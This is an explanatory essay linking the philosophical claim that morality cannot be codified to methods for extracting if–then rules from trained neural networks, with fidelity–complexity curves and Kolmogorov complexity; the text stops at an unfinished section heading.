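# What accuracy-versus-rule-count curves can show about whether a trained network hides a moral code

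## What would it mean for a trained network to hide a moral code, or to have none?

A codification of morality is a finite set of explicit rules that yields the right verdict for every case in a domain. The domain may be as narrow as promise-keeping or as wide as all human conduct. Many moral theories are attempted codifications. Jeremy Bentham's principle of utility, that right actions are those that produce the greatest happiness, would codify all of morality in a single rule if it were true. The uncodifiability thesis is the claim that no finite set of finite, exceptionless principles can capture the moral truths.

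Philosophers developed the thesis to describe the judgement of wise people, but it can also be applied to artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn from examples. Researchers can train a network on moral cases that people have already judged, and it can then judge new cases even though nobody wrote a moral rule into it. Such a network might show that good verdicts need no code, or training may have built a code into its internal numbers and nobody has identified it. To decide between these possibilities, we first need to define what it means for a network to hide a code and what it means to have none.

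### The uncodifiability thesis

The best-known defence of the thesis is McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell thought it implausible that any adult moral outlook could be written down as a universal principle. Aristotle had remarked that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. McDowell added that however subtly a person drew up a code, there would be cases in which applying it mechanically struck that same person as wrong. The person need not have changed their mind, because the code could have failed to capture what they thought all along. McDowell therefore rejected the view that a virtuous person deduces what to do from a universal principle and a fact about the situation, since that view requires a principle that someone could write down. An example of such a deduction is that one should comfort friends in trouble, this friend is in trouble, and so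 one should skip the party and talk to her.

McDowell's main argument is against the assumption that consistent judgement must have a statable principle behind it. Defenders of codes rely on this assumption when they answer that a code was poorly drafted and a better draft would do. In an example McDowell borrowed from Ludwig Wittgenstein, someone told to "add 2" continues the series correctly as far as 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, convinced that he is going on as before. Any stretch of correct behaviour is finite and fits many continuations, so the correct steps up to 1000 never established that a rule-driven mechanism in the mind was producing them. Even in arithmetic, people rely on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. Moral judgement relies on it more openly, and McDowell saw no reason to think it less rational for that. He made a similar point about teaching,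 where a pupil sees a few instances, hears some talk about why each was the thing to do, and goes on to new cases. The pupil's success is harder to explain if we suppose that it required grasping a universal formula from so little.

This argument removes a reason to expect a code, but it does not show that there is none. McDowell supported that stronger claim with the record of codes that fail and the remark that any universal formula would contain terms that raise their own hard cases.

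Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism, offered a more specific ground for doubt. Particularism is the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. Graff (2024), in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, treats it as a stronger claim than the claim that rules don't exhaust morality, since someone can accept the latter and still think that moral reasoning needs some rules. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy bases the view on the holism of reasons, the idea that a feature counting in favour of an action in one case may be irrelevant or count against it in another. Illegality, for example, is usually a reason not to do something, but it can be a reason to do it when the act is a protest against an intrusive law.

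Dancy then considers attempts to repair a principle by adding exceptions. A promise is a reason to act, unless the promised act is immoral, unless someone extracted the promise by duress, and so on, with "no obvious stopping point". He concedes that objectors may eventually run out of counterexamples, leaving a very complex clause. But he argues that this clause would be the wrong sort of thing, because it would include conditions that are not themselves reasons. The absence of duress, for example, is not itself a reason to keep a promise, but only allows the promise to be one. The long clause therefore guarantees that there is a reason somewhere within it, and he sees no need for such guarantees.

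Morality could be codifiable even if holism is true. Generalists, who give principles a fundamental role in morality, have replied that reasons might shift with context in a regular way that someone could write down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives an example of such a rule from Kant, who on one reading held that a person's happiness counts in favour of an action when pursuing it is consistent with the moral law and counts for nothing otherwise.

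Berker (2007), a critic of particularism, gives the most exact statement of the thesis in *Particular Reasons*. Particularists, he writes, hold that "no finite number of finite, exceptionless principles" could account for all the truths about right and wrong. Berker separates this into two claims. The first is holism, and the second is that no finite formula expresses what he calls the combinatorial function, which takes all the reasons present in a situation, with their directions and weights, and returns the rightness or wrongness of each available action. Particularists do not deny that this function exists. A function in mathematics is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, so even the instruction "add two numbers if both are even, otherwise multiply them" defines one. Berker argues that the two claims together leave particularists with no clear idea of what a reason is, much as physicists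 would have no clear idea of what a force is if the pull between two bodies changed with every other body present and no formula gave the total.

*Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024) gives a looser wording of the thesis, that there is no way to list the exceptions to moral principles "finitely or reasonably". A finite list of exceptions may still be far longer than anyone could reasonably use.

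### Learning from labelled cases, and extracting rules

A network receives each case as a row of numbers. In a simple design, one number might be 1 if the act breaks a promise and 0 if it does not, and another might show whether anyone is harmed. In a larger design, the numbers encode the words of a written description. The network multiplies these inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes each sum through a simple function. It repeats this through several layers to produce an output that its designers read as "wrong" or "not wrong". The weights start out random. During training, a program compares each output with the label people gave that case, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. After many rounds, the outputs match most of the labels, and the researchers test the network on cases they kept out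 of training. Graff describes one such experiment, in which Marcello Guarini trained a network on the moral intuitions of 60 college students and found that it generalized to new examples with some accuracy.

No one supplies a rule during training. The middle layers learn to represent features of the case that no single input records, and each feature is spread over many units, so inspecting one unit rarely reveals much. For this reason, some philosophers who accept the uncodifiability thesis have thought that machines could use networks to acquire moral judgement without a code. Graff doubts that they can acquire it reliably. Image classifiers with very high scores can switch from "panda" to "gibbon" after a change to the picture that no person would notice, and he compares such failures to Wittgenstein's man who writes 1004 after 1000. The training examples left open how to continue, and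 the network lacks the human background that leads people to continue in the same way.

Rule extraction is the search for explicit rules that reproduce a trained network's outputs. In the simplest approach, an investigator gives the network many cases, records its verdicts, and looks for a list of if–then rules that returns the same verdicts. One such rule might be "if an act deceives someone who has not agreed to it, then the act is wrong." Other methods derive rules from the network's weights and internal units. Either way, the investigator must choose a rule language, meaning the vocabulary and logical forms the rules may use.

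Fidelity is the share of cases on which the extracted rules agree with the network, whereas accuracy is the share on which the rules, or the network, agree with reference labels such as human judgements. Rules extracted from a network with a crude bias could have perfect fidelity but poor accuracy, because they would copy the bias exactly.

### Why every network trivially codifies itself

A trained network is a finite list of weights plus instructions for multiplying and adding. Unless someone has built in a random element, the same input always gives the same output. The weights and instructions are therefore a finite, explicit and exceptionless specification of every verdict the network can return, and if that is enough to count as a moral code, every trained network has one.

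The demand for a finite set of explicit, exceptionless rules is too easy to meet when the domain is finite. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe every case. There are then 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible cases, and a table listing each one with the network's verdict would meet the demand. So would a table in which a coin toss settled each verdict. The demand therefore rules something out only if the domain is open-ended or we adopt a stricter idea of what a rule is.

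Moral philosophers have considered a similar problem. Most accept that the moral supervenes on the non-moral, which means that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. A complete non-moral description of a right action and the world around it therefore yields the true generalisation that any action exactly like it in those respects is also right. Someone could in theory combine such descriptions for every possible case into one enormous list of alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that this list would not be a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing.

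In *Reasons and Moral Principles*, Väyrynen (2018) says that a principle must be more than true. It must be informative, and it must support claims about what would be the case if things were different, which a summary of past verdicts cannot do. It should also mention only features that bear directly enough on the verdict to help explain it, since irrelevant information can destroy an explanation. The clerk's table fails this last test because a row pairs one combination of 20 features with the verdict "wrong" without showing which of the 20 mattered.

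Unlike the table, the printed weights cover cases that nobody has listed, and an investigator can change one feature, run the network again and see whether the verdict changes. McDowell thought it idle to posit a psychological mechanism behind someone's grasp of a rule, but he allowed that a physiological mechanism could give good scientific grounds for predicting how that person would continue. We can inspect a network's mechanism to make the same kind of prediction. Still, predicting that the network will return "wrong" does not identify what makes the act wrong or establish that the verdict is correct. Berker describes critics of single-principle theories who hold that nobody could program morality into a computer even in principle. If they are right, every network errs somewhere, however well it scores on a finite test.

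A claim that a network has no moral code must therefore mean something narrower than that no finite specification exists. It may mean that the network has no compact rule set, one whose description is far shorter than a table of all the verdicts. Counting shows that most tables have no compact rule set. There are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> ways to fill in the clerk's table but fewer than 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> descriptions of under a million bits, so nearly all the possible tables have no description even 5 percent shorter than themselves.

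Size alone cannot settle whether a code is absent, however, because a network's weights are often a much shorter description than its table. Ten thousand weights of 32 bits each take up 320,000 bits, less than a third of what the clerk needs, and for a network that reads whole paragraphs the table would be too large for any computer to store. The claim that a code is absent is therefore always relative to a language for writing rules. It means that the weights are not what moral theorists meant by a principle, and that nothing much shorter than the table can be written in terms they would recognise, such as harm, consent and promising.

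### What failed extraction could mean

Suppose an investigator extracts rules from a network that judges moral cases well, but the rules reproduce its verdicts poorly. The method may have missed a compact rule. A definite rule may exist but be too long for anyone to understand. Or there may be no rule in the chosen language beyond the list of verdicts itself.

Grammar shows how a compact rule could go unnoticed. Native speakers can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why, although rules govern grammar. Generalists have used this comparison to argue that seeing what to do case by case does not rule out underlying principles. A compact rule recovered from a network would give them an example of a short code generating verdicts that seem to come from sensitivity to each case. It would also weaken any argument that there is no rule because nobody has managed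 to state one. It would not refute McDowell, who could reply that the code captures the network's verdicts and will be wrong wherever the network is. Nor would it refute Martha Nussbaum's argument for uncodifiability, which Graff recounts. She holds that some morally relevant features, such as the shared history of two friends, are unrepeatable. An encoding built from repeatable features leaves them out before training begins.

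Whether a rule too long to survey counts as a codification depends on how the thesis is worded. Suppose a rule with 5,000 clauses, many with exceptions, reproduces all 1,048,576 verdicts in the example. The rule is finite and as a whole has no exceptions, and the table has about 200 times as many rows as the rule has clauses. On Berker's wording, it would codify the network's verdicts, provided that its clauses qualify as principles. On Furlan's, it might not, because no one could reasonably state it. McDowell's target was a principle that could serve as a premise in someone's reasoning, and nobody reasons from 5,000 clauses. Guarini, in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, marks the difference by calling standards of restricted length and complexity surveyable.

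Whether the length of a moral code matters depends on what its principles are for. Philosophers distinguish standards, which explain why actions are right or wrong, from guides, which help people decide what to do. For example, "buy low and sell high" states what success on the stock market is, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful to an investor. A rule too long for anyone to take in could not be a guide, though it might still be a standard. Tsu asks in *Can Morality Be Codified* whether any set of principles codifies morality metaphysically speaking, and length alone doesn't rule that out. But length is a serious problem for anyone who hoped a code would settle disagreements or teach the young.

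If there is no rule beyond the list, each added clause accounts for only a case or two, and the rule set grows until it is about as long as the list. A network like this that judged well would be the nearest thing to a working model of particularism. Dancy has suggested that networks might show how people learn moral distinctions without principles, and his *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) answers the charge that particularists cannot explain how anyone acquires moral concepts. His opponents doubt that such a network is possible, since a bare list is no help with a case that is not on it. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith have argued that anyone who learns to apply moral terms to new cases must have picked up some pattern. The network's accuracy matters as much as the missing rule, because verdicts settled by coin toss almost certainly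 have no compact rule either, and they are no evidence for particularism.

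## How is a curve of fidelity against rule count drawn, and what do real curves look like?

A fidelity–complexity curve shows how closely a set of rules can reproduce a network's verdicts as the set grows. The horizontal axis shows the maximum size of the rule set, and the vertical axis shows the best fidelity reached within that limit. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have drawn such curves, or measured single points on them, for networks that detect heart disease, predict incomes or recognise handwritten digits. None of these networks makes moral judgements, but the method would be the same for one that did.

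### Measuring agreement and size

Fidelity (agreement with the network) and accuracy (agreement with the reference labels) are both most informative when measured on test cases that the investigator did not use to build the rules, because a long enough rule list can memorise the cases it was built from.

Fidelity may be high simply because one verdict is common. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, extracted small sets of rules from statistical classifiers simpler than neural networks. One classifier predicted whether a photograph on Flickr would attract many comments, and it answered "no" for about 63 percent of photographs. The extracted rules agreed with it 63.2 percent of the time, about as often as a single rule that always answered "no" would. They scored below 1 percent on a different measure,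 which rewards finding the "yes" cases. Readers therefore need to compare a curve's height with the fidelity of always giving the most common answer.

Many methods produce a decision tree, which sorts a case by a series of questions until it reaches a verdict at an end point called a leaf. Each path from the first question to a leaf is equivalent to one if–then rule. An investigator can measure the size of the result by the number of rules, the number of conditions in each rule, or the tree's depth, which is the largest number of questions on any path. Bologna and Hayashi (2018), in *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles*, report both the number of rules and the average number of conditions per rule. They also point out that an ordered list, in which each rule after the first begins "else if", looks shorter than it is, because each of those rules has the unstated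 condition that no earlier rule applied.

These measures can give very different impressions of the same tree. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves if every question has two answers, and the limit doubles with each extra level. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees that imitated neural controllers had about 1,800 leaves at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. That increase looks modest on a plot against depth, although the number of leaves more than doubles. Description length, which counts the bits needed to state the rules and their errors, is a less arbitrary measure.

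### Drawing the curve

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives the usual formula for the trade-off. The investigator looks for the rule set that minimises

loss of fidelity + λ × size,

where λ (lambda) is the price of each unit of size. A high price gives a short, rough rule set and a low price gives a longer and more faithful one, so repeating the search at several prices produces several points on the curve. Other investigators set a limit on size directly, or produce one complete list of rules and cut it off at different lengths.

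On a fixed set of cases, the best possible fidelity cannot fall as the size limit rises, because smaller rule sets are still allowed. Real curves sometimes fall anyway. In *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026), decision trees that imitated a classifier reached their best score early and then got worse with depth, because the deeper trees had fitted peculiarities of the training cases that did not carry over to the test cases.

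Search methods also miss good rule sets, because most tree-building programs choose one question at a time and never reconsider it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) proposes giving the network's outputs, in place of the correct labels, to exact solvers, which can find the best tree or rule list within stated limits. Without such a solver, a plotted point shows only that a rule set of that size can do at least this well.

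### Extracting rules from inputs and outputs

One approach ignores the network's internals. The best-known method of this kind is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN first replaces the labels on the training cases with the network's outputs. It then finds the question that best separates cases with different outputs, puts that question at the top of a tree, and repeats the process on each branch.

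An ordinary tree-building program runs short of data as the tree grows, because each question divides the remaining cases. TREPAN avoids this by generating new cases that satisfy all the conditions on a branch and running the network on them. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. To decide which branch to extend next, it multiplies the share of cases that reach each branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree, so the tree grows first where fidelity can improve most.

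The questions can take an "m-of-n" form, which is true when at least m of n conditions hold. For heart disease, the question might be whether a patient has at least two of three symptoms. TREPAN stops extending a branch once it is very likely that nearly all the cases there get the same verdict, and it stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit.

Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 questions and tested the method on four tasks. The trees agreed with the networks on 95.9 percent of test cases for predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes, 94.1 percent for heart disease, 92.4 percent for finding protein-coding stretches of DNA, and 85.7 percent for finding promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The trees had between 9 and 12 questions on average. Each result is one point on that task's curve, and changing the limit would give other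 points. Craven and Shavlik expected that some tasks would need very large trees for high fidelity.

### Extracting rules from the weights

It is also possible to work out the rules from the network's weights. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, explain their method with a tiny network that judges whether a tomato is ripe. A tomato is red or yellow, and small, medium or big. The network has five inputs, one for each of these properties, and each input is 1 if the tomato has the property and 0 if not. Two hidden units compute

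n<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(4·red + 1·yellow + 1·small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

n<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network classifies the input as "ripe" if n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub> − 1 is at least 0.

Every tomato has exactly one colour and one size, so the first sum simplifies to 3·red + medium + big − 3. For a yellow tomato this is negative, and n<sub>1</sub> is 0. For a red one, n<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the tomato is medium or big and 0 if it is small. The second sum simplifies to red + medium + big − 1, and working through the cases shows that n<sub>2</sub> is also 1 for red tomatoes that are medium or big and 0 for all others. The final sum is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for those tomatoes and −1 for the rest. The network is equivalent to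 three lines:

- If the tomato is red and big, it is ripe.
- If the tomato is red and medium, it is ripe.
- Otherwise it is not ripe.

We can now draw a small curve, counting the six possible tomatoes equally. The default line alone, "not ripe", matches the network on four of the six, a fidelity of 67 percent. Adding one rule raises fidelity to 83 percent, and adding the other raises it to 100 percent.

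For larger networks, NN2Rules lists the conditions under which each unit in the first layer is active, along with the sum it then computes. It combines these lists to get the conditions for the next layer, and so on up to the output. The finished list agrees with the network on every possible input.

However, an exact copy can be very large. The method in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) converts a ReLU network into a tree with one path for each pattern of active and inactive units. The paper's example network has five hidden units and so at most 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, patterns, but a network with a hundred units could have up to 2<sup>100</sup>.

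### Where the network is wrong

Rules that copy a network perfectly also copy its mistakes, so at 100 percent fidelity they are exactly as accurate as the network. When the network gets a case wrong, revising the rules to give the correct label makes them more accurate but lowers their fidelity. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this conflict the fidelity–accuracy dilemma.

Zhou's solution was to separate two goals that researchers had confused. Those who use the network as a tool for finding a readable system that performs well should judge the rules by accuracy and ignore fidelity. Those who want to understand how the network works should judge the rules by fidelity and ignore accuracy. For them, rules that are more accurate than the network are even a bad sign, because such rules cannot be describing what the network does. Whether a network hides a moral code is a question about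 how the network works, so fidelity is the right measure.

When there are only two possible verdicts, exactly one of the rules and the network is right in every case where they disagree. The accuracy of the rules can therefore differ from the network's by no more than the share of cases on which they disagree. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease network was 84.5 percent accurate and the tree disagreed with it on 5.9 percent of cases, so the tree's accuracy, which was 81.8 percent, had to lie between 78.6 and 90.4 percent.

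By the same reasoning, accuracy figures only loosely constrain fidelity. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports one network that was 96.3 percent accurate and extracted rules that were 94 percent accurate, and it treats the similarity of such figures as evidence of high fidelity. But those two accuracies are compatible with any fidelity from 90.3 to 97.7 percent.

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) report rules that outperformed the network they were meant to copy. They trained networks on medical records with typical values and tested them on records with extreme values. On one breast-cancer test, the network was 75.9 percent accurate and the rules 90.9 percent, so the rules must have disagreed with the network on at least 15 percent of the cases. When the rules were built from randomly generated inputs instead of real records, they became less accurate. The researchers attribute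 this to the network being unreliable where training data were sparse, and to the rules built from random inputs copying more of its behaviour there.

A formula can also have high fidelity to a network without reproducing the network's advantage over simpler models. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found this with some of the linear formulas fitted to networks that predict quantities. Several predicted worse than linear formulas fitted directly to the data. The small remaining disagreement between formula and network contained what the network had learned beyond linear relationships.

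### Four networks copied exactly

Lal and Mithal applied NN2Rules to four standard data sets. The networks predicted whether a person earned over $50,000 a year (Adult Income), whether a woman in Indonesia used contraception, whether a nursery school admitted a child, and whether a car was acceptable to a buyer. Each network was small, with six units in one hidden layer and three in the next. Lal and Mithal sorted the numerical features into three ranges, so each data set had a finite number of possible cases.

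They extracted a complete list of rules for the "yes" verdicts, with "no" as the default. They then made a shorter list of only the rules that applied to at least one training case.

| | Adult Income | Contraception | Nursery | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible cases | 108,864 | 18,432 | 12,960 | 1,728 |
| Rules needed to memorise the positive training cases | 1,793 | 344 | 6,663 | 414 |
| Rules in the complete list | 12,802 | 2,064 | 280 | 182 |
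| Rules in the shortened list | 553 | 134 | 242 | 163 |
| Fidelity of the shortened list | 0.992 | 0.959 | 0.985 | 0.945 |
| Its fidelity where the network is wrong | 0.982 | 0.933 | 0.531 | 0.538 |

On Adult Income, reproducing the network exactly took about seven times as many rules as memorising every positive training case. But the memorised list covers only combinations that occurred in the training data, while the complete list gives the network's output for all 108,864 possible cases, including many that no real person fits. The complete list is about an eighth as long as a table of all those cases. The Nursery network was far easier to describe, with 280 rules covering all 12,960 possible cases.

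On Adult Income, the shortened list of 553 rules reached a fidelity of 0.992 on the test cases, so the other 12,249 rules together added less than one percentage point. The shortened lists for Nursery and Cars kept about 90 percent of the rules, and fidelity on Cars still fell by more than five percentage points.

Lal and Mithal also plotted full curves. They sorted the rules by how many training cases each one covered and measured fidelity as they added them in that order. All four curves rise quickly at first, with Adult Income rising fastest, followed by Contraception, Nursery and Cars. But the horizontal axis shows the percentage of each network's complete rule list, and 20 percent is about 2,560 rules for Adult Income and 36 for Cars. The Cars rules would be much easier for a person to read, although the Cars curve is the least steep.

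The last row of the table matters most to anyone looking for a network's oddities. On Nursery and Cars, the shortened lists matched the network on only a little over half of the cases it got wrong. Lal and Mithal explain that networks tend to err where training examples were few or noisy, and that selecting rules by training cases discards the rules for those regions. Both figures probably come from very few cases, since 17 out of 32 would give 0.531 and 7 out of 13 would give 0.538. Even so, a list with an overall fidelity of 0.985 can match the network on its errors at a rate close to chance.

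The Contraception result is an example of Zhou's dilemma. The complete list matched the network's accuracy of 0.647, while the shortened list was less faithful to the network but slightly more accurate, at 0.654.

Lal and Mithal acknowledge that their method inflates the number of rules. To speed up the computation, it uses features in a fixed order, and a rule can include a feature only if it also includes every earlier one. In the tomato example, where colour comes first, the simple rule "small tomatoes are not ripe" becomes two rules, one for red and one for yellow. On Adult Income, a rule that depended only on the last of the nine features could split into as many as 54,432 rules. So 12,802 is an upper limit on the number of rules an exact copy needs, and a different search might find a much shorter list.

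### Curves for single layers

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, drew curves for the inner parts of networks. They presented the work at a workshop in 2019. Each of their rules predicts whether one unit is active from the state of the units that feed into it. The rules take the same m-of-n form that TREPAN uses, and the search looks for the rule R with the lowest value of

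L(R) = E(R) + βC(R).

E(R) is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree, so it equals one minus fidelity. C(R) is the rule's complexity, and β (beta) sets how heavily the search penalizes complexity. The search returns the most faithful rule it can find, whatever its size, when β is 0, and a single condition or a constant answer when β is very high. Running the search with different values of β gives the curve.

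To measure complexity, Odense and d'Avila Garcez count the conditions in the rule after writing it out with only "and" and "or". The rule "at least two of A, B and C" becomes "A and B, or A and C, or B and C", which has six conditions. In general an M-of-N rule has M × (N choose M) conditions, where "N choose M" is the number of ways to pick M things from N. They then take logarithms and scale the result to run from 0 to 1:

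C(R) = log[M × (N choose M)] ÷ log[the largest value possible for that unit]

One unit in a network that recognised pictures of clothing had 25 inputs. With a low penalty on complexity, the best rule for this unit required 5 of 13 conditions and had a complexity of about 0.49. A higher penalty gave a 3-of-4 rule with a complexity of about 0.14 and 1.7 times the original error. The highest penalty gave a single condition with a complexity of 0 and about five times the original error.

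Odense and d'Avila Garcez then compared three networks that recognised handwritten digits. All three had the same four layers. One used ReLU units in its first two layers, and another used tanh units, whose output levels off at high and low values. The third learned its first three layers as an autoencoder, learning to reconstruct the images before it learned to label them. In the ReLU and tanh networks, the most faithful rules for each layer had similar errors. As the rules were simplified, the ReLU errors rose gradually, while the tanh errors rose only once the rules were much simpler, and then abruptly. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that tanh units depend on fewer marginally relevant inputs.

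The layer mattered even more. In the ReLU and tanh networks, the third layer was much harder to describe than the first two, and allowing longer rules did not remove the errors. The final layer, which produces the verdict, was easy to describe. They confirmed this on networks trained for other images, and their accuracy figures measure agreement with the network, so they are fidelities:

| Final layer of the network for | Complexity with no penalty | Fidelity | Complexity with β = 0.1 | Fidelity |
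|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Clothing | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

Because complexity is measured on a logarithmic scale, the reduction for handwritten digits is larger than it looks. For a unit with 128 inputs, like those in that network's final layer, the drop in complexity from 0.7 to 0.06 corresponds to going from roughly 10<sup>27</sup> written-out conditions to about 200, with a loss of less than one percentage point of fidelity.

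The autoencoder reversed the pattern: its third layer was easier to describe than in the other two networks, but Odense and d'Avila Garcez found no accurate rules of any complexity for its final layer. Their abstract nevertheless lists autoencoders among the networks whose final layers are highly explainable. All three networks did the same handwritten-digit task, so the differences between their curves came from the type of unit and the way of training.

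These results are limited because the network supplied the correct inputs to each layer, so errors did not build up as they would in a chain of rules from image to verdict. The search also considered inputs only in order of weight size, which can miss the best rule. On smaller networks, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their method with CORELS, a program that finds provably optimal rule lists within set limits. At similar complexity, their rules were up to about three percentage points less faithful than those from CORELS. CORELS ran out of memory on one of those networks, so they could not make the same check on the larger ones.

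### Recent curves

Work from 2025 and 2026 has produced more curves and single points, and in several cases the first rule set a method produced was much longer than necessary. Kodavanti and colleagues evolved rule sets through repeated random variation and selection. When they selected only for agreement with the network, the rule sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions. When they also selected for brevity, the averages fell to between 1.5 and 14, and accuracy hardly changed. On one diabetes task, cutting the average from 197 conditions to 10 lowered accuracy from 72.1 to 71.3 percent. They do not tabulate fidelity, but the result is a reason not to treat the size at which a search stops as the size the network requires.

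A more complex model can even have lower fidelity. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree with 100 leaves chose the same action as a neural controller in 78.3 percent of test situations. A collection of 100 much larger trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, matched it in only 63.3 percent. This is probably because the training labels were sampled at random from the controller's preferences, and the larger model averaged over inconsistent labels while the single tree predicted the most common ones. The single tree's errors were mild, since its choice was among the controller's top three in 99.9 percent of situations.

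Some curves level off. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a search for equations, rather than if–then rules, that reproduce a network's predictions about a moving system. The fit improved as the equations grew, then flattened at a complexity of about 25, where complexity is roughly the number of terms and operators.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues came closest to drawing such curves for a language model in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025). They studied the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. They split each head's output into features, which are recurring patterns of activity, and looked for rules in the form of word pairs that switch a feature on.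 For instance, one feature is active when "then" follows an earlier "If". They plotted how well the rules predicted each feature's activity against the number of word pairs allowed.

The predictions improved as Friedman and colleagues allowed more pairs, and about 100 rules described most features well. Features in higher layers needed more rules, and the rules still fitted them less well. Some features also had exceptions that the simple rules missed. For example, one feature was active at the end of web addresses, but the word "twitter" earlier in the text suppressed it. The test was fairly easy because it used only the texts that activated a feature most strongly and texts that did not activate it at all. It left out borderline cases, where a short list of rules would be most likely to fail.

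## What do a plateau, a long tail and a straight line each measure?

The shape of a measured curve depends on both the network and the search that produced the curve. To interpret it, we need to know what the curve would look like if the search always found the best rules. The theory of such ideal curves goes back to the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who developed measures of the information in a single object in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory measures both rules and errors in bits, so it can distinguish verdicts that follow a very long rule from verdicts that follow none.

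### The shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. A million 0s have a low complexity, because a short loop prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than that can print them.

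We can write a network's verdicts on all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 yes-or-no features as a string of 1s and 0s, with 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong". The complexity of this string is the length of the shortest program that reproduces all the verdicts.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses this idea to define an ideal curve, which gives the smallest error that any explanation with a complexity of at most k bits could have. The error reaches zero only when k is as large as the complexity of the model itself, so any simpler explanation must disagree with the model somewhere. Exact rules can still be shorter than the network's weights. A network with millions of weights may compute the same function as a one-line program, and its complexity is then at most the length of that line.

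### Rules plus exceptions

Rules that are nearly right can still be part of an exact description if a list of exceptions follows them. This is a two-part code, and its length is

bits for the rules + bits for the exceptions.

Under the minimum description length principle, the best rules are those that minimize the total number of bits needed to describe the rules, plus the data given those rules. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that a complex model is justified only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the model's own length. *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists* (2019) applies the principle to lists of if–then rules, taking the cases as known and counting only the bits for the rules and the labels.

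To work out the cost of the exceptions, suppose the rules get a share e of N cases wrong. The description gives the number of exceptions and then identifies the right set of cases by its position in a list of all sets of that size. The position takes about N·H(e) bits, where

H(e) = e·log<sub>2</sub>(1/e) + (1 − e)·log<sub>2</sub>(1/(1 − e)).

H is Shannon's entropy function, which is 0 when the rules are never wrong and 1 when they are wrong half the time. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) uses the same method to describe the tosses of a biased coin.

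If the rules are wrong about 1 percent of the 1,048,576 cases, there are 10,486 exceptions, and identifying them takes about 84,700 bits, or 8 bits each. Giving the 20-bit address of every exception would take about 210,000 bits, because a list of addresses also records their order, which does not matter.

### Kolmogorov's structure function

Kolmogorov proposed plotting the best fit available at each description length. Let x be the string we want to describe. For a given number of bits α, consider every set S that contains x and that a program of at most α bits can list. The structure function is

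h<sub>x</sub>(α) = the smallest value of log<sub>2</sub>(size of S) among those sets.

In our example, x is the table of verdicts, and S might be the set of all tables that differ from the verdicts of five particular rules in exactly 10,486 places. The logarithm of the size of S is the number of bits needed to pick out x once we have S. The curve therefore shows how many bits are still needed to pick out x once we have the best model of each length.

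Kolmogorov wrote only a few lines about this function, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi worked out its properties in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*. The sum α + h<sub>x</sub>(α) cannot fall noticeably below the complexity of x, because the two parts together describe x and its complexity is the length of its shortest description. The curve therefore stays on or above the diagonal line where the sum equals that complexity. Before the curve reaches the line, the model is missing some regularity in x. Where they first meet, the model contains all the regularity and the remainder is noise. Beyond that point, each extra bit in the model removes only one bit from the remainder, so the extra bits only record noise.

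The ideal curve has no flat stretches, because it falls by at least one bit for each bit added to the model, apart from small corrections. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) show this in *Algorithmic statistics* by cutting the set S in half. One more bit in the model is enough to specify which half contains x, and the remainder becomes one bit shorter. Where a plot of fidelity seems to level off, the ideal curve in bits is still falling, at the minimum rate of about one bit per bit added.

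### Three policies

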